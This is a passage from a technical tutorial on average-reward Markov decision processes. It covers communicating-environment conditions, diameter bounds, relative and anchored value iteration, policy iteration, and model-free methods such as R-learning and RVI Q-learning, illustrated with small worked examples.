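The proof for communicating environments has three parts. The first is to find a recurrent class with the highest reward rate. Each deterministic stationary policy has at least one recurrent class, and under that policy an agent earns the same reward rate from every state in the class. A finite MDP has finitely many of these policies and so finitely many classes. Let $C$ be one with the highest rate, $\bar r_*$.

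No starting state allows a higher rate than $\bar r_*$. Under a deterministic stationary policy, the agent eventually enters one of that policy's recurrent classes. Which one it enters may be random, so the policy's reward rate is a weighted average of the rates of its classes, and none of these exceeds $\bar r_*$. Policies that use randomness, memory or a clock can't do better, because some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal.

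It remains to show that the agent can earn $\bar r_*$ from any starting state. Define the distance of a state outside $C$ as the smallest number of moves that could bring the agent into $C$, which is finite because the environment is communicating. In each of these states, choose an action that has a positive probability of reducing the distance by one. If there are $n$ states, the agent then has a probability of at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ of reaching $C$ within $n$ steps from any state. If it fails, it has at least the same chance in the next $n$ steps. The probability that it is still outside after $kn$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so it reaches $C$ with probability 1, after at most $n/\varepsilon$ steps on average.

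Once inside $C$, the agent follows the policy that earns $\bar r_*$ there. The journey costs it a finite amount of reward, and it may also enter $C$ at an unfavourable point. If $L$ is an upper limit on these losses together, its expected average over the first $N$ steps is at least

$$\bar r_* - \frac{L}{N},$$

which approaches $\bar r_*$ as $N$ grows. The journey therefore has no effect on the long-run average, just as leaving a machine switched off for a million steps has none.

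The same proof covers weakly communicating environments, because the agent is certain to leave the extra transient states for good after finitely many visits.

The policy in this proof has only one recurrent class, $C$. Every communicating MDP therefore has an optimal policy with a single recurrent class, even if some of its other policies have several. *An improved algorithm for solving communicating average reward Markov decision processes* (1991) uses this result. In stay-or-move, one such policy stays in room 1 and leaves room 2. "Always stay" is also optimal, which is why the optimality equation has solutions that differ by more than a constant.

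### The best rate, but not every policy's rate

In a communicating environment, the best rate is the same from every starting state, but a particular policy's rate may not be. Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, incorrectly write that the average reward of a stationary policy in a communicating MDP doesn't depend on the initial state. "Always stay" is a counterexample in the earlier version of the two rooms, where staying earns a reward only in room 2. The error doesn't affect their new regret bound, which is for ergodic MDPs, where the statement is true.

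If a policy has several recurrent classes, its rate can depend on the starting state, but it doesn't have to. In stay-or-move, for example, "always stay" earns 1 per step from both rooms.

### Testing for the condition

Wan and colleagues give a simple test of whether a known MDP is communicating. It is communicating if and only if a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state produces a Markov chain with one recurrent class and no transient states. Any such policy can be used for the test because, by a result Lee and Ryu restate, all such policies have the same transient states and the same recurrent classes.

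The test for weakly communicating environments also has to check that every state outside the recurrent class is transient under every policy. Suppose the agent can't leave room 2 but can still choose to stay in room 1. A policy that chooses at random will eventually move to room 2, so room 2 is its only recurrent class and room 1 is transient. But room 1 isn't transient under "always stay", so the environment isn't weakly communicating.

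Feinberg and Yang use a procedure to find states that an agent can avoid, and it also detects this. The procedure starts with the set of states in the random policy's recurrent class. In every state outside the set, it deletes all actions that could lead into the set. If this leaves a state with no actions, the procedure adds that state to the set and repeats the deletion step. If the set grows to include every state, the MDP is weakly communicating. Otherwise, the agent can stay among the remaining states forever. In the example, the procedure deletes "move" from room 1, but "stay" remains, so the environment fails the test. The number of operations is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of state-action pairs.

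Testing whether an MDP is unichain is much harder. Checking every deterministic policy would work, but an MDP with 50 states and two actions in each has about $10^{15}$ of them. Knowing which states the agent can reach from which isn't enough. Feinberg and Yang show this with two MDPs that have four states and three actions in each state. In both, the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, but only the second is unichain. In the first, each action leads with certainty to a different one of the other three states. A policy can therefore alternate between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, depending on where it starts. In the second, each action leads to two of the other states with probability 1/2 each. A recurrent class must then contain at least three states, so there can't be two of them among four states.

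Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proved that deciding whether an MDP *fails* to be unichain is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-satisfiability, into a question about an MDP. In 3-satisfiability, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause contains three statements, such as "$x_2$ is true" or "$x_4$ is false", and holds if at least one of them does.

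The MDP has two hubs, $a$ and $b$, and each variable has a "true" station and a "false" station. At either hub, a variable may be drawn at random, and the policy chooses which of its stations to visit. From every station, the policy returns to one of the hubs. A policy has two recurrent classes only if the agent can never travel between the hubs. For each variable, the policy must then use one station from $a$ and the other from $b$, so the stations used from $a$ give each variable a value of true or false. At hub $a$, a clause may be drawn instead of a variable, and the policy must go to a station that matches one of the clause's three statements. The agent avoids ending up at $b$ only if that statement is true under these values. A policy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause.

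Feinberg and Yang give a polynomial-time test for whether an MDP is unichain when it has a state that is recurrent under every policy, or a state where some action keeps the agent forever. In queueing and inventory problems, the state with an empty or a full buffer is typically recurrent under every policy. The unichain test remains NP-hard for communicating MDPs in general.

Tsitsiklis concludes that the weakly communicating condition is the natural one for asking whether the best average depends on the starting state. If an MDP is weakly communicating, the best average is the same from every state, whatever the rewards are. The condition is easier to check and covers more environments. It also can't be relaxed without looking at the rewards, because any MDP that isn't weakly communicating has a whole range of rewards for which the best average differs between states. For example, suppose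 the agent can stay in room 1 or move to room 2, but can't leave room 2. The best average from room 2 is the reward for staying there, and the best average from room 1 is the higher of the two rooms' rewards. These averages are equal if room 2's reward is at least as high as room 1's, but if we draw both rewards at random from the same continuous distribution, they differ half the time.

Tsitsiklis still considers the unichain condition useful when the agent must satisfy constraints, because it then guarantees that some stationary policy is optimal.

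### How far apart can two states be?

An environment can be communicating even if some journeys take billions of steps. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the diameter:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[T(s' \mid \pi, s)\right].$$

Here $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the number of steps an agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ takes to first reach $s'$. Each pair of states has a shortest expected time, achieved by the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average, and the diameter is the longest of these times. It depends only on the transition probabilities and is finite exactly when the environment is communicating.

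Stay-or-move has a diameter of 1. If the door sticks and each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.1, the diameter is 10.

A corridor of three rooms shows how the diameter can grow. Going left always works. Going right works half the time, and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it is. Each room to the right takes two steps on average, so the longest journey, from room 1 to room 3, takes four. Now suppose that a failed attempt sends the agent back to room 1 instead. The expected times $x_1$ and $x_2$ to reach room 3 from rooms 1 and 2 satisfy

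$$x_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2, \qquad x_2 = 1 + \tfrac12 x_1,$$

so $x_2 = 4$ and the diameter is $x_1 = 6$. With 11 rooms, the agent needs ten successes in a row, which takes $2^{11} - 2 = 2{,}046$ steps on average. If failed attempts only left it where it was, the same journey would take 20.

The diameter also limits how much a good starting state is worth. The conference version of the same paper, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, gives a short argument that assumes every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one agent starts in a good state and another in a bad one, and both have $N$ steps. The second agent can reach the good state in at most $D$ steps on average, then do what the first agent would have done. It misses at most the last $D$ steps' worth of reward, so the best totals from the two states differ by at most $D$, and the best averages by at most $D/N$. In the 11-room corridor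 with a diameter of 2,046, the best averages over a million steps differ by at most about 0.002. Over 2,000 steps, the bound is above 1, so it adds no information, because averages of rewards between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

In a weakly communicating environment with transient states, some states cannot be reached from others, so the diameter is infinite. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) therefore also uses the diameter of the communicating part alone.

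### Which practical systems qualify?

Queues and warehouses are the most plausible cases. An agent can usually empty a queue by turning customers away and fill it by accepting everyone, and it can restock a warehouse after selling out. Traffic signals are similar, since a jammed junction can clear. Recommender systems, which Wan and colleagues list among the applications of average reward, are less certain. If users who leave because of bad recommendations never return, the agent can't get back to the states in which it had them.

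Even when a physical system is communicating, its description as an MDP may not be, because the description can include states the system can't reach. Fruit and colleagues write that the assumption that all states are reachable "is rarely verified in practice". One of their examples is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. Designers usually allow every combination of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. But the car can only reach the left edge by moving left, so it can never be there with a positive velocity. In the video game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a full wall can't produce it. To remove such states, a designer would have to know in advance which ones they are.

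If a game always ends eventually and then restarts from the same position, the states reachable from the start form a communicating environment, because the agent can return to the start from any of them and then reach any other. A continuing task has no resets, so its own dynamics have to let the agent return to earlier states.

An environment with irreversible changes can still be weakly communicating. For example, a machine stops being brand new whatever its owner does, so "brand new" is transient under every policy. But the Mars rover that damages a sensor on a rock could have kept the sensor intact by being careful. If the rover can operate indefinitely with the sensor either intact or damaged, the environment isn't weakly communicating, and the best average can depend on whether the sensor still works.

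If a repair is possible but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding at each step, the environment may be communicating, but its diameter is at least a billion. If it is communicating, the best long-run average is the same whether or not the rover starts out damaged, but a damaged rover that operates for only a million steps is unlikely to be repaired in that time.

The condition matters even more when an agent has to learn how its environment works. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs*, describe weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class in which an algorithm can be guaranteed to find an optimal policy from a single stream of experience.

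## How is the best policy computed when the environment is known?

A planner that knows every transition probability and reward can compute a best policy without trying any actions. Take the machine example, where the repair crew succeeds with probability 0.5, and suppose the owner can also call an express crew, which costs 0.6 per step and succeeds with probability 0.9. With only two policies, we can compute both reward rates, which are 0.833 with the ordinary crew and 0.84 with the express crew. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so planners need a method that doesn't compare them all. Unless stated otherwise, the methods below assume a weakly communicating environment, where the best reward rate is the same from every starting state.

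### The optimality equation

The Bellman equation links the reward rate of one fixed policy to its differential values. The optimality equation does the same for the best reward rate, by taking the best action in every state:

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) - \bar r + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

The unknowns are the number $\bar r$ and the values $v$. An equivalent version has one value for each state-action pair:

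$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

The two are related by $v(s) = \max_a q(s,a)$. For the machine with two crews, one solution is $\bar r = 0.84$, $v(\text{running}) = 1.6$ and $v(\text{broken}) = 0$. In the broken state, the express crew has value $-0.6 - 0.84 + 0.9 \times 1.6 = 0$ and the ordinary crew has value $-0.84 + 0.5 \times 1.6 = -0.04$, so the express crew is better.

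A policy that takes a highest-scoring action in every state is called greedy. To see why a greedy policy is optimal, note that every action, good or bad, satisfies

$$r(s,a) \le \bar r + v(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

because $v(s)$ is the maximum over actions. Add up this inequality over $n$ steps of any policy, even one with memory. On average, the value subtracted for each step's next state cancels the value added when the agent is in that state one step later, so only the two ends remain:

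$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\Big] \le n\bar r + v(S_0) - \mathbb{E}[v(S_n)].$$

The last two terms stay bounded as $n$ grows, so dividing by $n$ shows that no policy has a reward rate above $\bar r$. For a greedy policy, every inequality is an equality, so the policy earns exactly $\bar r$. Therefore $\bar r$ is the best reward rate and is the same in every solution, and acting greedily on any solution achieves it.

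The same inequality implies that, over any number of steps, the greedy policy's expected total reward is below the best possible total by at most the span of $v$ (its largest entry minus its smallest). For the machine with two crews, this bound is 1.6 units of output.

### Value iteration without discounting

Value iteration starts with arbitrary values $V_0$ and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly, without the unknown $\bar r$:

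$$V_{k+1}(s) = (TV_k)(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big].$$

If $V_0$ is zero, $V_k(s)$ is the largest expected total reward the agent can collect in $k$ steps from $s$. This total grows without bound unless the best reward rate is zero. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, restate a classical result that $(V_k - V_0)/k$ is within $2E/k$ of the best reward rate, where $E$ is the largest difference between $V_0$ and a solution $v$. With the ordinary crew alone, both the machine's values keep rising by about 5/6 per iteration.

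With discounting, the operator $T$ would be a contraction. Each application would shrink the distance between any two value functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the values would converge. Without discounting, this fails because adding 10 to every entry of $V$ also adds 10 to every entry of $TV$, which leaves the two value functions equally far apart in any norm. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, therefore describe the operator as non-contractive in any norm. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, point out that it usually has no fixed point either. Applying $T$ to a solution $v$ gives $v + \bar r$, which equals $v$ only if $\bar r$ is zero.

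Adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action is best, so a planner can ignore it. The constant doesn't affect the span either, since a vector with equal entries has a span of zero. Chen and Nanda use half the span, which equals the largest difference between the vector's entries and the single constant closest to all of them.

In some environments, $T$ is a contraction in the span. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of going there. If every two pairs overlap by at least $\delta > 0$, then $T$ multiplies the span of the difference between two value functions by at most $1-\delta$. In the machine example, a running machine is next running with probability 0.9 and broken with probability 0.1, while a broken machine assigned the ordinary crew has probability 0.5 of each. The overlap is $0.5 + 0.1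 = 0.6$, so each iteration multiplies the span by at most 0.4.

This condition is demanding. A deterministic environment satisfies it only if every action in every state leads to the same next state.

### Relative value iteration

Since only differences between values matter, we can stop the values from growing by subtracting a constant after each iteration. White proposed this method, relative value iteration, in 1963. In its usual form, the planner chooses a reference state $s_0$ and subtracts that state's new value from every entry:

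$$h_{k+1}(s) = (Th_k)(s) - (Th_k)(s_0).$$

The reference state's value is then always zero, and the subtracted amount is an estimate of the best reward rate.

Take "broken" as the reference state and let $d$ be the value of a running machine. With only the ordinary crew, one application of $T$ gives $1 + 0.9d$ for running and $0.5d$ for broken. The new difference is

$$d' = (1 + 0.9d) - 0.5d = 1 + 0.4d.$$

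If $d$ starts at zero, its next values are 1, 1.4 and 1.56, and it tends to 5/3. The subtracted amount $0.5d$ tends to 5/6, which is the reward rate.

With both crews available, the broken state's new value is the larger of $0.5d$ and $-0.6 + 0.9d$. The express crew is worth its price if $d$ is above 1.5. Relative value iteration then goes as follows:

| Difference $d$ | Better crew | Lower bound on best rate | Upper bound on best rate |
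|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | ordinary | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | ordinary | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 1.56 | express | 0.804 | 0.844 |
| 1.6 | express | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The early rows give the best choices for a short horizon rather than for the long-run average. If the owner will scrap the machine in three steps or fewer, the ordinary crew is better because an expensive repair has too little time to pay for itself.

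The bounds in the table come from the residual $Th - h$, the amount by which one application of $T$ changes each value. By the same cancelling argument as before, the best reward rate can't exceed the residual's largest entry, and the greedy policy's rate can't be below its smallest. The greedy policy therefore loses at most the span of the residual, which the planner can calculate without knowing the best rate. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, add that a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest nonzero loss among them. Once the span of the residual is below that loss, the greedy policy is optimal. The smallest nonzero loss is about 0.007 in the example, but a planner usually doesn't know it in advance.

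### When the values never settle

Suppose an agent has no choices and alternates between states A and B, with a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. One iteration gives A a value of $1 + v(B)$ and B a value of $v(A)$, so the difference $d = v(A) - v(B)$ becomes $1 - d$. If $d$ starts at 0, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever, while the optimality equation is solved by $d = 0.5$.

This can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the environment also has a state C, in which the agent can stay for a reward of 0.4 or move to A for 0. To keep the environment communicating, the agent can also move from B to C for a reward of −1. With three steps left, an agent in C should stay for one step, then move to A and collect the 1, for a total of 1.4. If it moves immediately, it collects the 1 on its second step and nothing on its third, for a total of 1. The same is true for any odd number of steps, because staying once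 puts the agent in A on the final step.

If value iteration starts from zero and stops after an even number of iterations, the greedy policy takes the action that is best with an odd number of steps left. That action is to stay in C, and because the policy is stationary, it never leaves. It earns 0.4 per step instead of 0.5, however many iterations the planner runs. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) cites an earlier example of the same kind of failure, in which the policy's loss never goes to zero.

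The cure is to move only part of the way to the new values:

$$V_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)V_k + \alpha\, TV_k, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

For the two alternating states, the difference becomes $d' = \alpha + (1-2\alpha)d$, which converges to 0.5 for any such $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it reaches 0.5 in one iteration. Schweitzer combined partial steps with relative value iteration in 1971. According to Wan and colleagues, Platzman proved in 1977 that this version converges whenever the best reward rate is the same from every starting state. This condition holds in all weakly communicating MDPs.

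A partial step has the same effect as slowing down the environment, apart from the scale of the values. In *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a "lazy" version of an MDP, in which the agent stays where it is with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise moves as usual, collecting the usual reward either way. When $\alpha = 1/2$, each visit to a state lasts twice as long on average, so the share of time the agent spends in each state and its reward rate don't change. They prove that the best actions don't change either, but the occasional waiting makes the timing of any fixed cycle irregular.

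Half-steps slow convergence somewhat when there was no cycle to begin with. In the machine example with the ordinary crew, they multiply the error by 0.7 per iteration instead of 0.4.

Even in the lazy version, $T$ need not be a contraction in the ordinary span. Chen and colleagues assume that one particular state is reachable from everywhere under every deterministic stationary policy, and construct a special measure of distance that looks several steps ahead. In this measure, each iteration shrinks the distance by a factor of at least

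$$\beta = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K 2^K}\right)^{1/(K+1)},$$

where $K$ is the longest expected time to reach that state under any such policy. If $K$ is 10, the formula guarantees only that the distance halves every 78,000 iterations or so. The result is more useful for proving that algorithms converge than for predicting how long they take. It also doesn't cover stay-or-move, where "always stay" keeps the agent out of one of the rooms.

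### More than one solution

Adding the same constant to every value of a solution gives another solution. In a unichain environment, solutions differ only by such a constant, but a weakly communicating environment can have others.

In stay-or-move, where staying gives 1, moving gives 0 and the best reward rate is 1, the optimality equation for room 1 is

$$v(1) = \max\big[\,1 - 1 + v(1),\; 0 - 1 + v(2)\,\big].$$

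The equation for room 1 holds whenever $v(1)$ is at least $v(2) - 1$, and the equation for room 2 holds whenever $v(2)$ is at least $v(1) - 1$. Any two values that differ by at most 1 therefore solve both equations. The largest allowed difference is the reward lost by moving instead of staying, so it would be 0.1 if moving gave a reward of 0.9, and 0 if moving gave a reward of 1.

Schweitzer and Federgruen described the full set of solutions in 1978. Wan and colleagues deduce from this theory when the solutions for a weakly communicating MDP can differ by more than a constant. There must be two separate sets of states, each a recurrent class under some optimal policy. Travelling between them must also lose so much reward that no stationary policy that keeps visiting both is optimal. One example is a delivery company with two equally profitable depots and unpaid trips between them. It isn't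 enough for some policy to have several recurrent classes. If staying in room 1 gives −1 and every other action gives 0, "always stay" has two recurrent classes, but of these only room 2 is optimal, and the solution is unique up to a constant.

With this extra freedom, the starting values can determine which solution value iteration finds. In stay-or-move, if $v(1)$ starts 0.7 above $v(2)$, it stays 0.7 above. If it starts 3 above, the difference drops to 1 after one iteration and remains there.

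All of these solutions lead to an optimal reward rate, but some let the agent lose reward unnecessarily at the start. If $v(2)$ is exactly 1 above $v(1)$, staying in room 1 and leaving it are tied, so a greedy agent might leave and lose one unit of reward with no later benefit. An agent that needs a bias-optimal policy therefore can't use just any solution.

The extra solutions also complicate convergence proofs, because the solution is no longer unique up to an additive constant. Kar and colleagues instead bound the distance to the *nearest* solution. In any weakly communicating MDP, this distance is at most a constant times the largest absolute entry of $Tq - \bar r - q$, where $T$ is now the operator for state-action values. For rewards between 0 and 1, the constant increases with the travel times in the environment and decreases with the gap between optimal and suboptimal policies. In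 stay-or-move, the constant is 8.

### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, solves the Bellman equation for the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best under the resulting values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If the machine's owner starts with the ordinary crew, a running machine is worth 5/3 more than a broken one. The express crew's extra 0.4 chance of success is therefore worth 0.667, more than its price of 0.6, so the owner switches. Under the new policy the difference is 1.6 and the extra chance is worth 0.64, still more than the price, so the owner keeps the express crew and the algorithm stops.

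If the current policy's reward rate depends on the starting state, the algorithm has to prefer actions that lead to states with higher rates and compare differential values only to break ties.

In the worst case, the number of iterations that policy iteration needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye (2026) showed this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* by constructing deterministic communicating environments with at most four actions per state. The algorithm goes through loops that represent the binary numbers in order, each with a slightly higher average reward than the one before. With 880 states, it goes through more than six million policies that all earn less than 1/120 per step, although the best policy earns at least 8/9.

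Changing the actions in all the states at once causes the trouble. Zhong and Ye proved that if the algorithm changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement, then re-evaluates the policy, the number of iterations in a deterministic environment is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. This rule is a version of one that George Dantzig introduced for the simplex method. The bad examples also need rewards with very many digits. When rewards are whole numbers from zero up to a fixed power of the number of states, Howard's version is polynomial in deterministic environments too.

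The simplex method solves linear programs, and finding the best reward rate is one. The planner minimises $\bar r$ subject to

$$\bar r + v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The cancelling argument shows that any $\bar r$ satisfying these constraints is at least the best reward rate, and a solution of the optimality equation achieves equality. The unknowns in the dual program are the long-run shares of time spent on each state-action pair. The program maximises the average reward subject to the flow into each state equalling the flow out. For the machine, the optimal shares are 0.9 for running, 0.1 for express repairs and 0 for ordinary repairs. Both programs can be solved in polynomial time, with or without randomness. States with a share of zero still need actions, and the planner can choose ones that lead towards the states with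 positive shares.

### How fast is value iteration?

For a long time, guarantees for value iteration in weakly communicating MDPs showed only that it converges eventually. Lee and Ryu proved bounds that hold after any number of iterations $k$. With half-steps, the greedy policy's reward rate is within $4E/\sqrt{\pi k}$ of the best, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14… and $E$ is again the largest initial error. They got a better bound by pulling the values back towards their starting point instead of their previous position:

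$$V_k = \frac{2}{k+2}\,V_0 + \frac{k}{k+2}\,TV_{k-1}.$$

This "anchored" method loses at most $8E/(k+1)$ per step after $k$ iterations. If $E$ is 10, the bounds guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 per step after about 5 million iterations with half-steps and about 8,000 with anchoring.

Lee and Ryu also proved that anchoring is close to the best possible in the worst case. Their lower bound applies to methods that build new values from the starting values and earlier residuals. For each $k$, there is an environment where the residual's largest error relative to the best reward rate is still at least $E/(k+1)$ after $k$ iterations. They conclude that the "correct" rates for average reward are of order $1/k$, much slower than the geometric rates for discounted reward.

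That conclusion is too broad because their hard environment needs at least $k+2$ states, so it only limits a method's first $n-2$ iterations on an environment with $n$ states. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, proved that ordinary value iteration converges geometrically in the span if there is only one optimal policy and it has a single recurrent class. The alternating states A and B show that this policy must also be aperiodic. In tests on two small MDPs, convergence remained geometric as the discount factor rose from 0.8 to 0.999.

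A method with a better worst-case bound can also be slower on a particular problem. For the machine with the ordinary crew, 20 iterations of relative value iteration give the value difference, 5/3, correct to seven decimal places. After 20 anchored iterations from the same start, the difference is only 1.42, because anchoring keeps pulling it back towards zero. Anchoring is a safeguard for environments where relative value iteration converges slowly or not at all.

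In multichain environments, where the best rate may depend on the starting state, the planner must also steer the agent towards the best region it can reach. This requires a second equation alongside the optimality equation, which restricts the agent to actions that don't reduce the best rate still available to it. Lee and Ryu's bound for this case applies only after a possibly very large number of iterations, and they conjectured that the problem was harder than in weakly communicating environments.

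Zurek and Chen disproved this for the error in the optimality equation. Their algorithm runs $n$ ordinary iterations to estimate the best rate from each state, then $n$ anchored iterations with these estimates subtracted. For large $n$, the error is at most about $13E/n$, which matches the lower bound except for the constant. Their bound on the policy's loss also includes the longest expected time any policy can spend on actions that reduce the best available rate. This time is zero in a weakly communicating environment, because no action can reduce that rate.

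## How does an agent learn the best policy from experience?

A planner deciding whether to call the express crew for the broken machine knows that the repair succeeds with probability 0.9. A learning agent doesn't know this probability and only sees whether the machine is running after it calls the crew. The algorithms in this section are model-free, so the agent never estimates the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair and corrects one entry after every step. It can then act by choosing the action with the largest value in its current state. If it stored values only for states, it would still need the transition probabilities to work out where each action leads.

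The model for all of them is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced for discounted reward. Suppose the agent takes action $A$ in state $S$, receives reward $R$ and arrives in state $S'$. It then updates

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between the pair's value as estimated from the latest step and its current value in the table. The step size $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this error that the agent adds to the table's value. A single outcome is noisy, but the noise averages out over many small updates. The agent also has to keep trying actions with low estimated values, because those estimates may be wrong. A common rule, $\epsilon$-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise.

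An average-reward version of this method sets $\gamma$ to 1 and subtracts the best reward rate from each reward. Without the subtraction, the entries would grow without end, as they do in undiscounted value iteration. The agent doesn't know the best rate, and the three main algorithms differ in how they estimate it.

### R-learning

Schwartz gave the agent a separate running estimate, $\hat r$. In R-learning, the table update is

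$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\big[R - \hat r + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)\big].$$

If $A$ is the best-looking action in $S$ after this update, the agent also updates the estimate, with a step size $\beta$ of its own:

$$\hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \beta\big[R + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - \max_{a} Q(S,a) - \hat r\big].$$

The second update adds the change in value to the reward, so a step that earns nothing but brings the agent closer to a large reward can still count as an average step. Schwartz explains that once the values are correct, this sum averages to the best reward rate for an optimal action and to less for any other. The agent therefore ignores exploratory steps when it updates $\hat r$. In stay-or-move, where staying gives 1 and moving gives 0, an agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves on about 5% of its steps. If it counted those steps, its estimate would settle near 0.95 instead of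 1.

Schwartz compared R-learning with Q-learning in an environment with two loops, where the shorter loop gives less reward per step. R-learning found the better loop about seven times as fast as Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, and over forty times as fast as Q-learning with 0.999. Discounted values have to grow from zero to roughly the reward rate divided by $1-\gamma$. The shorter loop's values grow faster, so for a long time it looks like the better choice. R-learning's estimate of the average reward, $\hat r$, also has to rise from zero, but only to the reward rate itself. When Schwartz added 100 to every reward in another environment, R-learning made no progress until $\hat r$ had reached about 101.

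These tests were small, and Schwartz had no proof that R-learning converges. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh (1994) derived similar algorithms, including a variant of R-learning that updates $\hat r$ on every step, but also gave no convergence proof. *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, a section of the 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, notes that R-learning seemed to have trouble converging in some MDPs.

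In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) describe the need for two step sizes as a known weakness. Their variant is for actions that take varying amounts of time. It estimates the reward rate with a modified harmonic mean of the rates of individual actions, which doesn't always match their stated objective, total reward divided by total time. For example, two one-minute actions that earn 1 and 3 give 2 per minute, but the harmonic mean of their rates is 1.5.

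### Reading the reward rate off the table

Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar (2001), in *Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost*, gave the first full convergence proofs for average-reward versions of Q-learning. One of their algorithms, RVI Q-learning, is a sampled form of relative value iteration. Earlier researchers had not built on relative value iteration because it can fail to converge when its value estimates are updated at different times. Abounadi and colleagues avoided this problem by using step sizes that shrink over time.

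RVI Q-learning has no separate estimate of the reward rate. It computes one from the table with a reference function $f$:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\big[R - f(Q) + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)\big].$$

The simplest choice for $f(Q)$ is the current value of one fixed state-action pair, called the reference pair. Other choices are the largest entry in the table and the mean of all entries.

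To see why this can work, suppose the table has settled, so that the expected correction to every entry is zero. The entries then satisfy the optimality equation with $f(Q)$ in place of $\bar r$. That equation has a solution only if $\bar r$ is the best reward rate, so $f(Q)$ must equal that rate. If $f(Q)$ is the value of a single reference pair, that value therefore settles at the best reward rate, and the other values settle relative to it.

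The reference function must also correct drift in the table. If $f(Q)$ is too low, the agent subtracts too little from each reward and the entries tend to rise, which must in turn raise $f(Q)$. The main requirement is therefore that adding the same constant to every entry raises $f(Q)$ in proportion. The value of one pair minus the value of another can't serve as $f$, because it stays the same when every entry rises by the same amount. A small change in the table must also cause only a proportionately small change in $f(Q)$, and $f$ must scale with the table, apart from a constant.

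Mahadevan identified estimating the reward rate independently of the values as crucial to the convergence of several earlier algorithms. This isn't always necessary, since RVI Q-learning converges with an estimate computed entirely from the values.

### A reference pair that the agent rarely visits

With a single reference pair, the estimate of the reward rate changes only when the agent updates that pair. In stay-or-move, for example, the agent might start with a table of zeros, a step size of 0.2, and staying in room 1 as the reference pair. It stays in room 1 once, moves to room 2, and stays there once.

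The first step has a TD error of 1, which raises the value of staying in room 1 to 0.2. The estimate of the reward rate is now also 0.2. The move from room 1 has an error of $0 - 0.2 + 0 - 0 = -0.2$, so its value falls to −0.04. Staying in room 2 has an error of $1 - 0.2 + 0 - 0 = 0.8$, so its value rises to 0.16.

If the agent stays in room 2 for another 20 steps, about as long as an agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would on average, the estimate remains at 0.2 and the value of staying in room 2 rises by 0.16 per step to 3.36. In any solution of the optimality equation, the values of staying in the two rooms differ by at most 1, so much of this rise is an error that the agent has to undo. Each further stay in room 2 changes the value by 0.2 times 1 minus the estimate, so staying can lower the value only once the estimate exceeds the true rate of 1.

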